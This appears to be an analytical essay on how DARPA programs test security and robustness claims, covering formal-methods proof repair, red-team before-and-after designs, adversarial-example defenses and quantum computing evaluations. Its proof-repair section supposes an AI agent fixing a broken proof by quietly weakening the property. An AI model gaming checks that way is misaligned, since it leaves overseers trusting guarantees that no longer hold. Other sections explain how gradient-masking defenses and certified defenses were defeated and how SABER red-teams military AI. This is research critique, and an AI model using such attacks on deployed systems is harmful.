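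DARPA cited Amazon as evidence that automatic repair was possible. Amazon's tools had adjusted the proofs for its encryption software after 953 of 956 code changes in a year. This figure is a share of code changes rather than lines of proof, so PROVERS teams can't compare their percentages with it.

The share of serious findings that remain has a different weakness, which is that it leaves out flaws introduced during repair. If a team repairs eight of ten serious flaws but introduces five new ones, only 20 percent of the original findings remain, but the system still has seven serious flaws. Sandia would need to count the new flaws too.

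Teams also propose the properties they will prove. A bidder asked whether the red team would examine these properties as well as look for vulnerabilities, and DARPA answered only that the team would concentrate on security. In HACMS, some of the most serious remaining problems came from specifications that didn't match what people expected. The PROVERS red team may find such problems, but no one is clearly responsible for checking for them.

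The most demanding part of the plan is that ordinary developers without training in formal methods must demonstrate the tools in phase 3. In phase 1, experts in formal methods could take part without limit. The phase 3 requirement guards against skilled analysts making a mediocre tool look good, a problem that STAC never solved.

DARPA did not give bidders a minimum score for continuing in the program. It planned to fund phase 1 from its basic research budget, which Tether had exempted from go/no-go reviews, and the later phases from its applied research budget.

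### What PROVERS teams have reported

According to Trustworthy Systems, phase 1 ran from March 2024 to March 2025. If the later phases kept to their planned lengths, phase 3 began around September 2026 and will end a year later. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any red-team findings, proof-repair percentages or usability scores from the program, and the results so far come from the teams.

*Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports that the Collins drone software ran on the seL4 kernel without modification. In a simulation that included the real type of processor, the software completed a surveillance mission with several drones and behaved as it had in an earlier flight. Two applications did not fit on the single processor core that the team used for seL4, so they ran in the simulator instead. The test is good evidence that engineers can put a verified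 kernel under existing software with little effort. It provides no evidence about resistance to attacks, and the kernel's proof doesn't cover the mission software.

The best evidence about ordinary engineers is much less encouraging. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes BAE Systems' search for tools that its own developers would accept. The developers had no training in formal methods, and their software was in C++.

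Some of the tools required annotations, extra lines that specify what a piece of code should do. A five-line loop that adds the numbers from 0 to 9 needed seven lines of annotation. With these, the tool proved that the loop finishes and that the result is greater than 0, which is also true of a program that always returns 1. The developers decided that annotating a large program would take too long. They also had no written requirements for individual functions, so they would have had to invent the specifications first.

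They preferred tools that run on existing code without extra work. But these produced more than 160,000 warnings, about 40,000 of them in outside libraries, and many were only for possible flaws. Li and colleagues also ran several tools on a short program with known bugs. Two found nothing, one gave a single warning, another gave three, and the most thorough gave 17 but missed a memory leak that another tool caught.

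This is one team's account of its own experience, without a formal user study. Still, a DARPA contractor has little reason to exaggerate how much its engineers disliked the program's main idea. Most of the tools existed before PROVERS, so the results serve better as a baseline than as an evaluation of the program. Sandia could learn a lot by giving the same developers the finished PROVERS tools in phase 3.

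Specialists have had more success with annotations. In an abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), Gus O'Hanley of Galois describes using CN, an annotation tool that matured during PROVERS, to verify an existing network driver for a deployed system. The team built its model of the network device from the manufacturer's datasheet. In another abstract, Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney warns that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. The proof therefore depends on a world model that somebody should check against the hardware.

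### When AI repairs the proofs

DARPA chose its proof-repair measure in 2023, when proofs required scarce experts. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that by October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem had used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. PROVERS teams are also using AI. John Hatcliff of Kansas State University describes agents that write models, code and proofs for the Collins team, while people check the properties and audit the work at set points. Collins Aerospace (2026) is using language models to write specifications for parsers, the programs that interpret incoming data.

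If agents do most of the repairs, the percentage of lines that people change by hand could fall close to zero. It would then be a poor measure of which team has the better tools, and an even poorer measure of whether the engineers understand what the new proof establishes. An agent might repair a broken proof by weakening the property, which takes no manual work. A better measure for phase 3 would be how often ordinary developers notice that a specification is wrong or has become weaker after an update. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), about security software that AI agents wrote and verified, likewise concludes that the bottleneck moves from writing software to specifying it correctly.

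### Two attacks within 18 months

The Resilient Software Systems Accelerator pays for applying formal methods to existing military software. Kathleen Fisher, by then the head of DARPA's information technology office, announced it in June 2025, and the solicitation followed in September. Each 18-month project pairs a team that has a formal-methods tool with a defense contractor that has a system to try it on. Eligible systems include weapon guidance, communications and the software in aircraft and ships.

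The projects have three steps, according to HigherGov's *Resilient Software Systems (RSS) Accelerator*. A government evaluation team attacks the system and reports its vulnerabilities. The contractor and the tool builders then apply the tool, and the evaluation team attacks again to measure the improvement. DARPA expected to start in December 2025 and estimated the first attack for around March 2026.

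One company asked whether it could submit an existing red-team report instead of undergoing the first attack. DARPA refused, because it had designed the program "to provide independent verification of improvements." The refusal mattered because a poor result before repairs makes any later result look better. A company with several old reports could have submitted the worst one, or one that listed flaws its engineers had already fixed.

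These before-and-after tests, like those in HACMS, can establish quite a lot. If the evaluation team breaks into a system in the first attack and the same method fails in the second, the builders have probably closed that route. Testing the same system twice also avoids having to find two similar systems to compare. The projects should also show whether contractors can use these tools on real military software, how long it takes and what it costs, which nobody could learn from a quadcopter built for research.

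### Testing a tool with the same tool

The evaluation team is independent, but it relies partly on the builders' own tool. DARPA told bidders that the team would look for vulnerabilities using the bidders' formal-methods tool, along with openly available commercial tools for comparison. The builders then use the same formal-methods tool to make repairs, and the team uses it again in the final assessment.

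Both assessments miss the flaws that the tools can't detect, so a fall in reported flaws can overstate the improvement. Suppose a system has 100 flaws. The builders' tool detects 40 and the commercial tools detect 30, including 20 that both detect, so the evaluation team reports 50. The builders repair the 40 that their tool detects, and the second assessment finds the other 10. Reported flaws have fallen by 80 percent, but actual flaws have fallen by only 40 percent, from 100 to 60. Skilled attackers would also look for flaws that the tools miss, which should narrow the gap between these figures, but only if they have enough time and access. DARPA left open whether the team would get everything it needs to rebuild the software.

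The comparison with commercial tools is useful for showing which flaws each tool can find at the start, but it does not show what good engineers could have repaired with the commercial tools in the same time.

### Why the second result may be better

The builders receive a list of vulnerabilities after the first attack, and DARPA helps decide which to fix first. Any competent team with that list could make the system safer by changing passwords, updating old libraries and correcting the faulty lines of code. The second attack would then find fewer flaws even if the formal-methods tool had contributed nothing.

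The second attack could also be weaker. The evaluation team may have less time or less experienced people, or may concentrate on the flaws it reported before. If a system has 40 flaws and the attackers find half of them in 2026 but only a quarter in 2027, the number found falls from 20 to 10 even though none were repaired.

The comparison can also understate the improvement. In an abstract for the seL4 Summit, Alistair Woodman of the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation writes that AI analysis of code went from producing mostly worthless reports in early 2025 to finding critical vulnerabilities in early 2026. Attackers in 2027 may have far better tools than in the first assessment, and could find as many flaws even if the system has become much safer.

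DARPA could separate these effects by adding two comparison systems to the final assessment. One would be an untouched copy of the original software. The other would be a copy that different engineers had repaired with ordinary tools, given the same list of vulnerabilities and budget. Those engineers would be a control team like the one in STAC. In this invented example, the first attack found 20 serious flaws.

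| Version attacked at the end | Serious flaws found |
|---|---|
| Untouched original | 14 |
| Repaired with ordinary tools | 6 |
| Repaired with formal methods | 4 |

Without the two extra copies, DARPA would report that formal methods had reduced the number of flaws from 20 to 4. The copies would let it see that, of the 16 flaws that disappeared, 6 did so because the second attack was weaker, 8 because of repairs that any good team could have made, and only 2 because of formal methods.

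The untouched copy would require little more than a few extra weeks of attacks. The second repair team would be expensive, and HigherGov lists the Accelerator at an estimated value of only $2 million. DARPA could still afford the team for one or two projects, or it could withhold a random half of the first findings from the builders. If the tool removed the withheld flaws as often as the others, that would show the builders had done more than fix the flaws reported to them. Withholding findings would leave known flaws in military software for over a year, so it would be safe only on a copy that nobody uses.

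Counting flaws may also undervalue formal methods. A proof of memory safety rules out flaws that neither attack would have found, which matter a great deal if real attackers have years to look. Evaluators can credit this by reporting what the builders proved, and under which assumptions, alongside the number of successful attacks.

DARPA also has a stake in these results. Military Embedded Systems reports that at the event where Fisher announced the Accelerator, the agency's deputy director told the audience, "Today is the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era." DARPA describes the Accelerator's goal as driving broad adoption of formal methods. The evaluation team can still do honest work, but its client has already decided what result it wants. Companies receive fixed payments for completing milestones, and DARPA has announced no penalty for disappointing results in the second attack.

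### The Capstone projects

DARPA is also running larger projects with the military services. *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes jointly funded projects on operational platforms, each lasting about 24 months. They will assess how much security the tools add and how much money, time and expertise they require. The Air Force was the first service to take part and chose the MQ-9 Reaper drone, according to MeriTalk. Lessons from the Capstone and the Accelerator will go into a guide for other military programs.

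By December 2026, DARPA had apparently published no before-and-after results from PROVERS or the Accelerator. The most informative public account is *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a presentation by the Pentagon official responsible for software research. Shull reports that a 2025 assessment of one military product found that formal methods had improved cost, quality and schedule, but gives no figures. The presentation lists as future work a way to compare formal methods with "alternative security approaches," a comparison the Accelerator's design leaves out.

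A Senate committee has already directed the Pentagon to plan how to move DARPA's formal methods into production across the military. Shull proposes five levels of adoption, from an automatically generated description of a system's structure to proofs of security against a defined threat model. Contractors at either end could say they had applied formal methods, so a before-and-after result means little unless it includes the level.

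If the Accelerator has kept to its schedule, its final reports are due around July 2027. The government will have carried out both attacks, but the companies will write the reports that compare them.

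## GARD and AI Quantified: testing claims about learned systems

PROVERS and the Accelerator deal with ordinary software, which engineers can specify piece by piece. With a neural network, it is hard even to define precisely what counts as recognizing a stop sign. Researchers have also been bad at judging how secure their own networks are.

The best evidence concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. For instance, changing the pixels in a photograph of a cat by amounts too small to see can make an image classifier label it a truck. Researchers published many defenses and usually tested them themselves. In 2018 and 2020, two groups of outsiders with one member in common examined 22 of these defenses and defeated or weakened 20.

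### Why the developers' tests misled them

In the usual attack, the attacker uses the network's weights to calculate the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the network's error. The attacker then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and may repeat both steps thousands of times while keeping the total change within an agreed limit.

A defense can stop this search by making the network classify altered images correctly. It can also make the gradient useless, so that the attacker doesn't find the altered images that would still fool the network. The developers see a failed attack in both cases.

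Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defenses that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, excluding any with proofs. To keep the test fair, they attacked each defense on a dataset its developers had used and under the developers' own threat model. Seven defenses relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker, and the attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

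| Defense | Accuracy under the developers' attack | Accuracy under the outsiders' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Transforming the image, for example by compressing it | Over 60% | 0% |
| Randomly resizing and padding the image | 33% | 0% |
| Cleaning the image with a second network | 46% | 9% |
| Encoding pixels as steps, plus training on altered images | 80% | 30% |

The resizing defense's developers had tried attacks on a small, fixed set of random sizes and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible." Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random sizes and reduced the defended model's accuracy to zero. For compression, which has no usable gradient, they compressed the image normally but calculated the gradient as if compression had changed nothing. The resulting gradient was inaccurate at each step but good enough over many steps.

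In the original tests of the pixel-encoding defense, altered images made for a different network reduced accuracy to 67 percent, while an attack with full knowledge of the defended network reduced it only to 80 percent. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so the second attack must have been failing for some reason other than the network's robustness. The encoding made the network easier to fool than adversarial training alone, which trains a network on altered images and kept accuracy at 47 percent under the same limit.

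Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs that a defense has useless gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers then began to treat the list as a sufficient test, although some such defenses don't show the signs. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case.

### Better self-tests and the same result

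In response to the criticism, more developers tested their defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defense. The share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all 13 defenses they chose from three major conferences. Most of these defenses gave the model no added protection.

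Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defenses to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but they fixed the list in advance and reported every result. If outsiders could defeat only 80 percent of such defenses, the chance of defeating 13 randomly chosen ones in a row would be about 5 percent.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the developers' own. Many developers had taken an attack that defeated an earlier defense and reused it without adapting it to their own. Others had set the search to maximize a quantity that didn't correspond to a wrong answer, so even a perfect search could have failed. Tramèr and colleagues sent their findings to all the developers. One group didn't reply, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked.

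Developers can overestimate their own defenses without being dishonest. When an attack fails, the defense may be strong or the attack may be weak, and the developer has spent months hoping for a strong defense. The way developers combine results can also make a defense look stronger than it is. Suppose two attacks each fool a network on 40 of 100 images, but on different images. Accuracy is 60 percent under either attack alone, but only 20 percent against an attacker who can try both. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend counting an image as safe only if every attack on it fails.

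DARPA still regarded the problem as unsolved in 2025, when it cited the "brittleness of AI models" as a reason to start SABER, a program on military AI. In June 2026, DARPA (2026) published a list of open research challenges in AI security and reliability. Eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies had helped settle the list at a workshop in January.

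### Separate testers in GARD

DARPA had invited bids for a program on these defenses in February 2019, a year after the first set of failures. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) describes three phases of 12, 18 and 18 months. TA1 teams would develop theories and defenses, and a single TA2 team would build the software for testing them. No organization could hold contracts in both TA1 and TA2. DARPA would separately recruit a government evaluator to design the test scenarios and run the evaluations.

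Intel and Georgia Tech led one of the defense teams, according to I-Connect007's *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks*. The test platform, Armory, came from Two Six Technologies, the successor to the company that had been STAC's control team. In *armory*, Slater and Cadalzo explain that a configuration file starts each test inside a container, a package of software that runs the same way on different computers. The attacks came from a shared library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and the nonprofit MITRE supplied datasets and scenarios, as ExecutiveGov reports. GARD researchers also used a public collection of real photographs containing printed patches designed to fool object detectors.

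With Armory, a developer can no longer report a good score without revealing the attack settings, because anyone can rerun the file. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* lists the platform, the toolbox, a dataset and training materials as available to all researchers. Bruce Draper, who was managing GARD by then, compared this openness to cryptography, where people improve a method by letting others try to break it (DARPA (2021)).

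But a repeatable attack can still be weak. DARPA planned to rely exclusively on published attacks, which the TA2 team would adapt to each scenario, for example by making an attack on digital images work on physical objects. Tramèr and colleagues found that attackers also have to adapt to each *defense*, and that this cannot be automated. DARPA's plan did not require the evaluator to adapt attacks in this way. The evaluator might have done so anyway, since Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques and DARPA planned to give attackers full knowledge of the networks in phase 3. The defense teams would also know the scenarios well in advance, so they could prepare for particular attacks.

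### Two scores and their limits

DARPA set numerical targets for GARD using four measurements of accuracy. Let *N* be a network's accuracy when nobody attacks it, and *A* its accuracy under attack with no defense. *D* is its accuracy under attack with the new defense, and *B* its accuracy with an existing defense such as adversarial training. The two main scores are:

share of lost accuracy recovered = (*D* − *A*) / (*N* − *A*)

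improvement over the existing defense = (*D* − *A*) / (*B* − *A*)

| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of lost accuracy recovered | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Improvement over existing defense, still images | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| Improvement over existing defense, sound and video | 1.3 | 10 | 100 |

The pixel-encoding defense from 2018 shows how much these scores depend on the attack. An ordinary network for the same images was right 95 percent of the time normally and about 0 percent under attack. Adversarial training, the existing defense, raised accuracy under attack to 47 percent. With the developers' figure of 80 percent, the pixel-encoding defense would have recovered 0.84 of the lost accuracy and scored 1.7 against adversarial training, passing both phase 1 targets. With the outsiders' figure of 30 percent, the scores fall to 0.32 and 0.64. DARPA was right to require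 the second score, because the defense would still have narrowly passed the first target despite being worse than adversarial training.

The later targets can be mathematically impossible to reach. A perfect defense has *D* equal to *N*, so its improvement score on these images would be 95/47, or about 2, which is below the phase 3 target of 3. A score of 100 is possible only where the existing defense recovers less than about 1 percent of the lost accuracy. GARD used larger datasets, on which existing defenses were probably weaker, but the score still depends as much on the old defense as on the new one.

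DARPA also wrote that the targets had to be "in the 90th percentile" of a team's results on random samples. This could mean that nine samples in ten had to reach the target, or that only the best one in ten had to. The difference would matter a great deal if funding depended on the scores, but it apparently didn't, because DARPA planned to weigh them alongside other measures, such as computing costs.

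DARPA doesn't appear to have published any GARD team's scores. The program's clearest public legacy is its testing tools, which outsiders can use to check new defenses but not to find out whether GARD's own defenses met the targets.

### What a proof about small changes covers

Some developers avoid the contest between attacks and defenses by proving that no small change to an input can make the network misclassify it. For example, an invented detector takes three brightness readings between 0 and 1, *a*, *b* and *c*, and reports a stop sign if the score 2*a* − *b* + 3*c* − 2 is above zero. For one photograph the readings are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, so the score is 0.9.

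An attacker who can change each reading by at most 0.1 can lower the score by at most 0.2 through *a*, 0.1 through *b* and 0.3 through *c*, or 0.6 in total. The score therefore stays at 0.3 or higher, and the detector still reports a stop sign. This holds for every attack within the limit, including attacks that nobody has invented. Proofs for deep networks are much harder, but the claim has the same form.

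However, a sticker that lowers *c* from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the score to −0.3, and the detector misses the sign. The proof is still valid because it covers only changes of up to 0.1, and the sticker causes a change of 0.4. The proof also covers only this photograph. If the readings had come from a billboard showing a stop sign, the same proof would have guaranteed that the detector kept giving the wrong answer.

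*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes Shadow Attack, a technique for breaking certified defenses, which come with a proof that they resist changes to an image up to a certain size. The attack makes changes that exceed this limit but that people hardly notice. Researchers choose the limit to keep the mathematics manageable, and attackers have no reason to stay within it.

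### From a network to a vehicle

Assured Autonomy, another DARPA program, sought assurance for vehicles with learned components, which requires a broader claim than GARD's. GARD's main scores measure how often a model gives the right answer, but a vehicle's evaluators have to measure what the vehicle does, such as how far it strays from its lane or how often it hits something.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures. Suppose a car's camera network processes 10 images a second and gets one in 1,000 wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a minute is about 45 percent. Most of these errors might be harmless, because the car can ignore a single image that disagrees with the ones before and after it. But if the errors cluster, for example when the sun is low, the network could miss a pedestrian for two full seconds and still be 99.9 percent accurate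 over several hours.

A guarantee about the car would therefore need to cover its brakes, its controller and the range of situations it will meet, all of which the world model describes in guaranteed safe AI. A proof that small pixel changes don't matter could be one step in establishing that guarantee. An evaluation team would still have to drive the car in conditions its builders hadn't chosen, since the proof doesn't show how often real images fall outside its limits.

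### Predicting what a language model can do

DARPA is now looking for guarantees about generative AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), DARPA invited mathematicians to develop theories that predict how well a model will do on problems it hasn't been tested on. The program page explains that testers now give AI systems quizzes designed for people, although just rewording a question may change a model's answer.

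AI Quantified has two phases of 18 months. TA1 teams produce the theories, and TA2 teams test them on large models and datasets. No company or university can work in both areas, even as a subcontractor. A government evaluation team helps TA2 teams design the tests. In *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the software company Kitware announced that it had received $3.7 million to lead the testing.

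The TA1 teams have to make three kinds of prediction:

- For specific problems, a team uses a model's results on some problems to predict its results on others. The prediction should be within 5 percent of the measured value.
- For classes of problems, it predicts how a model will respond across a whole type of task or subject.
- For "natural classes," it predicts which of several models will do best, for example whether Llama or Phi-2 is better at logical reasoning.

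The first phase covers specific problems and classes of problems, and the second covers combinations of classes and the choice of model design. DARPA also planned to give publicly available models extra training before testing them. This presumably stops the theory teams from studying the exact model in advance, as STAC's hidden programs did. The models DARPA named in 2024 are now very old by the field's standards, but Kitware plans to test the theories on current, full-scale models.

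### How much a 5 percent error hides

The 5 percent target is easy to reach if the test problems resemble the ones a team has already seen. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of a large set of similar questions correctly. A team sees its results on 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and has to predict its score on another 500. Without any theory, the team can predict the score it has already seen and be within 5 percent of the actual score about 93 percent of the time.

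Meeting the target is informative only if the new questions differ from the old ones, as they will when people use the model. DARPA wants the theories compared with existing methods, and Kitware plans to generate difficult problems from outside the original subject area. Simple guesses like the one above would be a useful control, since a theory that does no better than they do hasn't explained anything.

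A 5 percent error can also be far too large for safety. If a team predicts that a model will act correctly 99.9 percent of the time and the measured rate is 95.2 percent, the prediction is within 5 percent of that rate, but the model fails 48 times as often as predicted. Evaluators could avoid this by scoring the predicted failure rate instead, although they would need many more test questions to measure rare failures.

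Even a very accurate prediction of a model's test scores does not guarantee how the model will behave in the world. Someone still has to show that the test resembles the hospital or battlefield where people will use the model.

Kitware has proposed an "evaluation card" that records the claims and constraints for each AI system and serves as a contract between developers and evaluators. If both sides agree on the card before the test, a theory team can't narrow its claim after seeing a bad result.

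DARPA doesn't appear to have published any test results from the program. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) lists a contract DARPA awarded to SRI International on May 15, 2025. If the first phase started then and kept to its planned length, it ended around November 2026, so the first evaluation may have happened only recently.

### Attacking military AI in the field

In the laboratory attacks on image classifiers, the attacker had perfect control of the input and usually full knowledge of the network. But a soldier who puts a misleading pattern in a field can't control the light, the weather or the angle from which a drone sees it. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) therefore treats the laboratory results as an upper limit on what attackers can do in practice.

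In SABER, DARPA is building a red team to find out how close real attackers can get to that limit. Contractors develop tools for the red team, including physical objects, electronic interference and ways to break into the computers that train or run the AI. Other research programs provide the systems under test, which use AI to classify what their sensors detect. A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the effects.

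SABER plans two nine-month exercises, one with a self-driving ground vehicle and one with small drones. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) identifies the ground vehicle as one from RACER, the off-road driving program. The red team will try to slow the vehicle down and make the drones fail their missions. Each exercise has week-long experiments in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The red team will start without passwords or the neural networks' parameters, but DARPA will vary how much the team knows about each system to measure how much that knowledge helps. HACMS gave its red team the source code from the start, so nobody learned how much having the code helped.

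DARPA scores the red team's effectiveness as

1 / (θ₁*P* + θ₂*T* + θ₃*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the three weights θ add up to 1. The score should rise above its month 1 baseline by 10 percent in month 3, 20 percent in month 6 and 40 percent in month 9.

The red team can reach these targets without doing more damage. With equal weights, both later attacks in this invented example score 40 percent above the baseline.

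| Attack | Speed under attack (*P*) | Time (*T*) | Cost (*C*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Faster and cheaper | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 1.45 |
| More damaging | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.45 |

An attack that takes little effort is a real threat because an enemy can use it often. But one attack slows the vehicle by a tenth and the other nearly stops it, so DARPA would need to publish all three quantities. It should also fix the scoring weights before the first experiment. Otherwise, the government team could influence the score both by attacking well and by helping decide what counts as a good attack.

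The program's hypothesis, stated in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), is that a red team with the new techniques and tools will assess battlefield AI more effectively than a team without them. A government team runs the baseline experiment with existing tools, then attacks the same kind of vehicle three more times. Some of the improvement could therefore come from practice, as in STAC. A control team that kept the old tools throughout would show how much.

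Kitware, the tester in AI Quantified, also has a $4 million SABER contract to develop software and take part in the field tests (Kitware, 2026). HigherGov lists another SABER contract that started in February 2026. If the program began then and has kept to its schedule, the first exercise started around June 2026 and will end around February 2027. DARPA has apparently published no results yet, and some may stay secret because it expected part of the work to be classified.

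## Cutting teams: the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, ACE and ARPA-E

None of the verification programs described so far offers a clear case of DARPA dropping a team for failing a test. HACMS had no planned cuts, CyberPoint didn't explain why two STAC teams were missing from the last engagement, and neither HACCS nor PROVERS had a score that teams had to reach. These programs therefore can't show whether cutting teams improves research. Funders in quantum computing, forecasting and energy research have been more open about cutting teams.

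### How DARPA checks quantum computing companies

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. A large one could in theory simulate some chemical reactions and break common encryption far faster than any ordinary computer. But qubits are error-prone, and nobody has yet built a machine that corrects the errors well enough to be worth its cost.

Several companies promise a useful quantum computer within a few years. DARPA started the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) in July 2024 to find out whether any of them can build one by 2033. "Our opening position is skepticism," the program manager, Joe Altepeter, told DARPA's news service. DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), a solicitation for new entrants, describes the program's three stages in detail.

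| Stage | Expected length | Maximum payment | What the company provides | What DARPA wants to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 months | $1 million | A design for the whole computer | Is the design plausible? |
| B | 12 months | $15 million | A research plan, with its risks and the prototypes that would reduce them | Could the plan produce the computer? |
| C | About 36 months | $300 million | A final design, components and prototypes | Can the company build it as designed, and will it work? |

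In Stage A, a company receives up to $150,000 for a kickoff meeting, $500,000 for presenting its draft design in month 4 and $350,000 for a final report in month 6. These are payment milestones, not go/no-go milestones. A company can complete all of them and still not reach Stage B, because DARPA invites companies at its own discretion.

Companies also have to spend their own money. DARPA's Stage C payments in any year can't exceed half of what the company spends developing the computer that year. To collect $300 million over three years, a company would have to spend at least $200 million a year. This discourages companies from proposing designs they don't believe in, but it also favors companies that are already rich.

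*The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)*, a briefing by one of the program's managers (Stoutimore, 2025), explains how the evaluation team judges a Stage A design. Systems engineers grade 50 items on a five-level scale from "does not meet" to "greatly exceeds." The items cover the computer's physical parts, how it works, and the company's processes, such as planning to reduce risks. Physicists examine particular technical problems more closely, and a third group estimates what the computer would be useful for.

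The checklist makes it harder for a company to win with one impressive component and no plan for the rest. However, in its solicitation, DARPA doesn't set a minimum grade or explain how the team combines 50 grades into one decision.

By July 2025 the team had more than 290 experts from 11 organizations besides DARPA, doing the work of about 137 full-time employees. Its contractors may not be affiliated with any QBI company or with a direct competitor of one. This restriction is stricter than DARPA's usual rule for testing contractors.

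The government is less detached from the companies than its contractors are. On October 8, 2026, the Department of War, DARPA's parent department, announced a conditional $150 million loan to PsiQuantum, one of the companies in Stage C (*Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives*, 2026). The department may soon have a financial interest in a company that DARPA is still evaluating.

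### Who advanced

QBI grew out of a pilot program for underexplored approaches. DARPA (2023) chose Atom Computing, Microsoft and PsiQuantum for the pilot and later added QC82. Only Microsoft and PsiQuantum reached the final phase, which DARPA (2025) treats as equivalent to Stage C. Altepeter told Breaking Defense (2025) that he hadn't expected anyone to get that far.

In April 2025, DARPA (2025) named 16 of the 18 companies it had chosen for Stage A. DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) lists 11 companies that had reached Stage B by November. *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that four of these (Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ) entered Stage C in October 2026. At that point, DARPA's program page showed six companies in Stage C, seven in Stage B and two newer entrants, Google and Quandela, in Stage A.

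DARPA did not necessarily reject the seven original companies that weren't on the Stage B list, and it doesn't publish a list of companies that failed. Companies entered at different times, and DARPA removes a company from its public list when the company completes a stage, then restores it only after signing the next contract. Two of the seven had also been bought, Oxford Ionics by IonQ and Atlantic Quantum by Google.

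DARPA officially judges each company in QBI on its own merits, not in competition with the others, and any number may pass, including none. This is a sensible way to find out whether something is possible, because a good design remains plausible even if a rival produces a better one. But DARPA offers to evaluate viable approaches only as far as funding allows.

### A company that came back

Atom Computing uses individual atoms, trapped with light, as qubits. In October 2023, during the pilot program, it announced a machine with 1,180 qubits, among the most anyone had built, but DARPA still dropped the company. Atom Computing then applied to QBI, passed Stages A and B, and is now in the final stage with the companies that beat it in the pilot.

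Atom Computing may have improved its design, or DARPA may have been wrong the first time. The question had also changed. PostQuantum's *DARPA's Most Rigorous Quantum Evaluation Is Led by Its Least Proven Contenders*, an opinion piece by the consultant Marin Ivezic, points out that the pilot was meant to find underexplored approaches, and several other groups were already working with atoms. DARPA has not published its reasons, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

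The case shows that a cut need not be permanent. DARPA's 2026 solicitation lets earlier participants apply again if they have something new. But Atom Computing could return partly because it had other funding. A university group that depended on DARPA might have broken up before the next solicitation, in which case nobody would have learned whether it deserved a second chance.

### Microsoft's evidence

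Microsoft's place in Stage C has led to a dispute about how much outsiders should trust DARPA's judgment. The company wants to build qubits that naturally resist errors, using a very thin wire, part semiconductor and part superconductor, that should have a state called a Majorana zero mode at each end. The qubit stores information in the wire's parity, meaning whether it contains an even or odd number of electrons. Stray particles can easily change the parity unless the wire has a superconducting gap, a range of energies in which it has no available states.

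In February 2025, Microsoft published a paper in *Nature* about measuring the parity of such a wire. Microsoft claimed more in its public announcement than in the paper. Fortune (2025) reports that *Nature*'s editors added a note to the review file warning that the results were not evidence of Majorana zero modes. In 2021, researchers funded by Microsoft had retracted an earlier *Nature* paper on Majorana modes.

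Microsoft used its own automated test, the topological gap protocol, to find settings at which the wire had a gap. In *Comment on "Interferometric single-shot parity measurement in InAs-Al hybrid devices"*, the physicist Henry Legg (2025) ran the test on Microsoft's published data and found that the same region could pass or fail depending on which measurements he included.

One reason is that the test compares an electrical signal with 5 percent of its maximum. Suppose the signal is 4 units in the region of interest and reaches 100 elsewhere in the data. The region passes because its signal is only 4 percent of the maximum. If the analyst uses a narrower range of magnetic fields, in which the signal reaches only 60, the region fails because 4 units is nearly 7 percent of the new maximum, even though the wire hasn't changed.

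Legg also found that Microsoft had given *Nature*'s reviewers a wrong answer. The reviewers had asked whether any other regions passed the test, since the parity measurement should work there too. Microsoft said there were none, but one device had at least one other passing region. The company's plotting code had displayed only the largest. When Legg looked at the underlying electrical measurements, which the paper didn't show, he saw no clear gap.

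*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the critique in June 2026, according to *Critique published by Nature challenges Microsoft's quantum computing claims* (2026) from the University of St Andrews, Legg's employer. Microsoft defended the measurements in a reply published alongside it. The company had also built a device with a different superconductor. Microsoft Quantum's *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs-Pb Tetron Device* (2026) reports that the device's parity typically lasted about 20 seconds, while qubit operations take around a millionth of a second. That is a large margin if the device works as Microsoft believes, but Ivezic notes that the paper demonstrates only one of the two kinds of measurement that a complete qubit needs.

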